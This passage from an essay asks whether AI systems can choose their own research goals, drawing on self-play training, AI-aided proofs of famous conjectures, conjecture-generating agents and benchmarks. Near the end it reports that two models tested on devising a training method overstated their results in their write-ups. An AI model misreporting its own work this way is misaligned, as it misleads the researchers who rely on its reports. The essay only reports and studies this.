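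The reward also doesn't require variety. A proposer could take one pattern, such as reversing a list and then doubling it, and add another step whenever the solver caught up. *Absolute Zero* reports, however, that the proposed programs became more complex and more varied during training, by automatic measures of their structure. R-Zero, a related system with separate models for posing and solving, subtracts points for questions that resemble others in the same batch. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also raises the question of entropy collapse, in which reward training concentrates a model's probability on fewer outputs.

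Variety collapsed under reinforcement learning in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), where models proposed ways to improve the training of other models and a program tested them. Evolutionary search, which builds on the best ideas so far, found a method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard one. Reinforcement learning raised the average quality of the ideas but didn't improve the best ones, because the model converged on simple ideas. One would expect this from rewarding the average. Suppose a safe idea always scores 50, while a daring one scores 70 a tenth of the time and 20 otherwise. The daring idea averages only 25, so training would discourage it, even though it's the only way to reach 70.

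In these experiments, too, people had decided what to improve.

### Old questions, new methods

In 2026, AI settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics and computer science. People had posed all of these:

| Question | Who set the goal | What AI supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit distance conjecture | Paul Erdős, 1946 | A construction that disproves it (May) |
| Jacobian conjecture | Dates back to Ludwig Kraus, 1884 | A map that disproves it (July) |
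| Minimum spanning trees in linear time | Computer scientists, decades ago | The main ideas of an algorithm (November) |
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | A proof (November) |

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. An OpenAI model found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls the construction surprising and says it "had escaped the expert community".

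The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn, for example, three numbers into three others. Under the conjecture, if a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample after another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, suggested the problem. Alpöge credited "fable", Anthropic's model. The new map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (1, 0, 2) and (0, 6, −142) to (2, 6, 0), so nothing can undo it. Anyone can check this by hand, but the test came from the people who stated the conjecture.

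A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects a whole network with the lowest total weight, such as cable length. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that finds one in time proportional to the number of links, without using random choices. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. The best earlier guarantee for a method without random choices was slower by a factor that never exceeds about four for any realistic network, so removing it has little practical value. The goal matters because computer scientists want to know exactly how fast the problem can be solved, and the model inherited that standard along with the problem.

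Many other results follow the same pattern. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) lists ten that OpenAI announced in August, including three on Erdős problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* says AI's greatest mathematical successes have been answers to Erdős's questions.

The methods, however, can be new, and mathematicians take them up quickly when they find them useful. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a proof in which ChatGPT skipped the first steps that everyone else had tried. It used a formula well known in related fields that nobody had applied to this kind of question. The mathematician Terence Tao said it had revealed "a new way to think about large numbers". The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports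 that after another of the year's AI proofs, people took only a week to adapt its central technique and disprove a second conjecture.

Each lemma, or intermediate result, in a long proof is also a goal, and a model may have to define new objects just to state it. Proofs of old conjectures could therefore contain new goals. This seems unlikely for the unit distance result because, according to Gangloff (2026) in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, the ideas behind it were all in the literature already. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is too recent to judge. Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asks whether anyone will ever understand it. If it contains a useful new definition, mathematicians may need years to find it.

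### Has anyone taken up a machine's question?

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, ask whether human mathematicians still have any ability that AI lacks. Choosing questions is an obvious candidate. A good counterexample to that would be a definition, conjecture or research question that a language model introduced and people then pursued. No clear case seems to exist yet, though several come close.

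In an earlier case with a different kind of AI, Davies and colleagues trained neural networks to find relationships between known properties of mathematical objects such as knots. The networks found a correlation, which mathematicians then turned into a theorem. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the AI's role as an "intuition pump". The AI led people to a question they hadn't asked, which most of the agents here haven't done. But people chose the properties to compare, worked out what the correlation meant and wrote the conjecture.

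The most detailed case with a language model comes from Das (2026), in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness*. Das used HypothesiX, an agent built on GPT-5, to generate 78 conjectures about prime numbers. One prompt asked for an inequality between the number of primes up to x and the number of twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. The prompt didn't ask for a new function, but the agent defined one:

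B_Q(x) = Σ min(π(x; Q, r), π(x; Q, r + 2))

Here π(x; Q, r) is the number of primes up to x that leave remainder r when divided by Q. The sum runs over remainders r for which neither r nor r + 2 shares a factor with Q. The simplest case is Q = 6. Apart from 3 and 5, twin primes sit on either side of a multiple of six, so the first leaves remainder 5 and the second leaves remainder 1. Up to 100, 12 primes leave remainder 5 and 11 leave remainder 1, so B₆(100) = 11. Eight twin pairs start below 100.

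The agent conjectured that the number of twin pairs, π₂(x), never exceeds this function by more than two:

π₂(x) ≤ B_Q(x) + 2

for every x from 7 upwards and every Q that is a multiple of six and has no repeated prime factor. Das tested this for Q = 30 and Q = 210 up to a million and found no exceptions.

The conjecture is false as stated, however. When Q = 30,030 (the product of all the primes up to 13) and x = 13, every prime up to 13 divides Q, so none of them counts and B_Q(13) = 0. But there are three twin pairs up to 13 (3 and 5, 5 and 7, 11 and 13), which is more than the two the conjecture allows. Das also proved a weaker version, in which the allowance can depend on Q, and this counterexample doesn't affect it.

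Das presents the function as progress on the Birch test, which requires a machine's discovery to be automatic, concrete and important enough to start new research. The definition is concrete, and Das reports that it's unknown in the literature, but it rests on the simple idea that there can't be many more couples than there are members of the rarer partner. Das's prompt had also named the two quantities to compare, so the goal came from a human. Das argues that the function could lead to new methods for studying primes, but no one else seems to have followed this up. The function may pass the first check and clearly passes the third, but its case on the second and fourth is weak.

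Other researchers are now building agents to propose conjectures. The agent in *MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a partial argument to each conjecture and states exactly what remains to be proved. This gives other people a definite problem to work on, though they may not want to. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) points out that earlier automated systems don't directly aim for "high taste" problems, the kind that mathematicians would consider important.

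### Why a new definition is hard to judge

Taste may be easier to learn for theorems than for definitions. Gangloff studied Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors list the main theorems and definitions at the top of each file. The study scored various measures by the chance that each ranks a listed item above an unlisted one, so random guessing would score 50%.

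| Evidence used | Main theorems | Main definitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features available from the start, such as length | 78% | 61% |
| How much later work used the item | 58% | 68% |
| A language model's rating | 76% | 55% |

For theorems, adding later use to the features available from the start didn't improve the score. The best theorems had proofs that were long relative to their statements and rested on deep chains of earlier results from several fields. For definitions, later use was the best guide. A definition is valuable mainly for what people can do with it, which they can't see when they first write it down.

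This is a problem for agents that use a language model to filter out uninteresting goals, as OMNI-EPIC does. A goal that passes the second check depends on a new definition, and the model in Gangloff's study judged definitions only slightly better than chance. Such a filter could easily discard the most original proposals. The model was Qwen2.5-32B, from 2024, and a newer one might do better. But the study also checked Mathlib's history and found that a definition's form didn't predict how much people would use it later.

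Gangloff suggests keeping a new definition provisionally and judging it by its use. Lenat's program AM already did something like this. It slowly lowered the worth it assigned to each concept, and raised it again whenever it found something interesting about that concept. This gave numbers with many divisors a chance that Lenat wouldn't have given them.

### Finding a hidden goal

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, tests whether a player can work out the rules and what counts as winning by trying things out. It doesn't test whether the player can choose its own goals. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain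 Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

This progress is impressive, and the skill is important because an agent that can work out an unfamiliar environment will notice more things worth trying. But each game's designers have already written a winning condition and hidden it from the player. In the pair g = (z, R), the test R exists before the model makes a move, and the model has to recover it. A model that ignored the winning condition and tried to arrange the tiles in an original pattern might be inventing a goal, but it would score nothing. We therefore can't judge from a model's score, high or low, whether it can invent goals.

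Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested invention more directly, though with a goal that people had set. The researchers asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that the models hadn't seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to work with. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

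Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method from their training. Such tests are hard to repeat because each one works only until models learn the answer. The failure also seems at odds with the new minimum-spanning-tree algorithm, which appeared the following month. The newer model behind the algorithm may explain some of the difference. The kind of problem probably matters too, because a model can check each step of a proof, whereas testing a training method requires expensive experiments with noisy results. Choosing a new goal gives even less feedback, since its value may not be clear until other people have used it.
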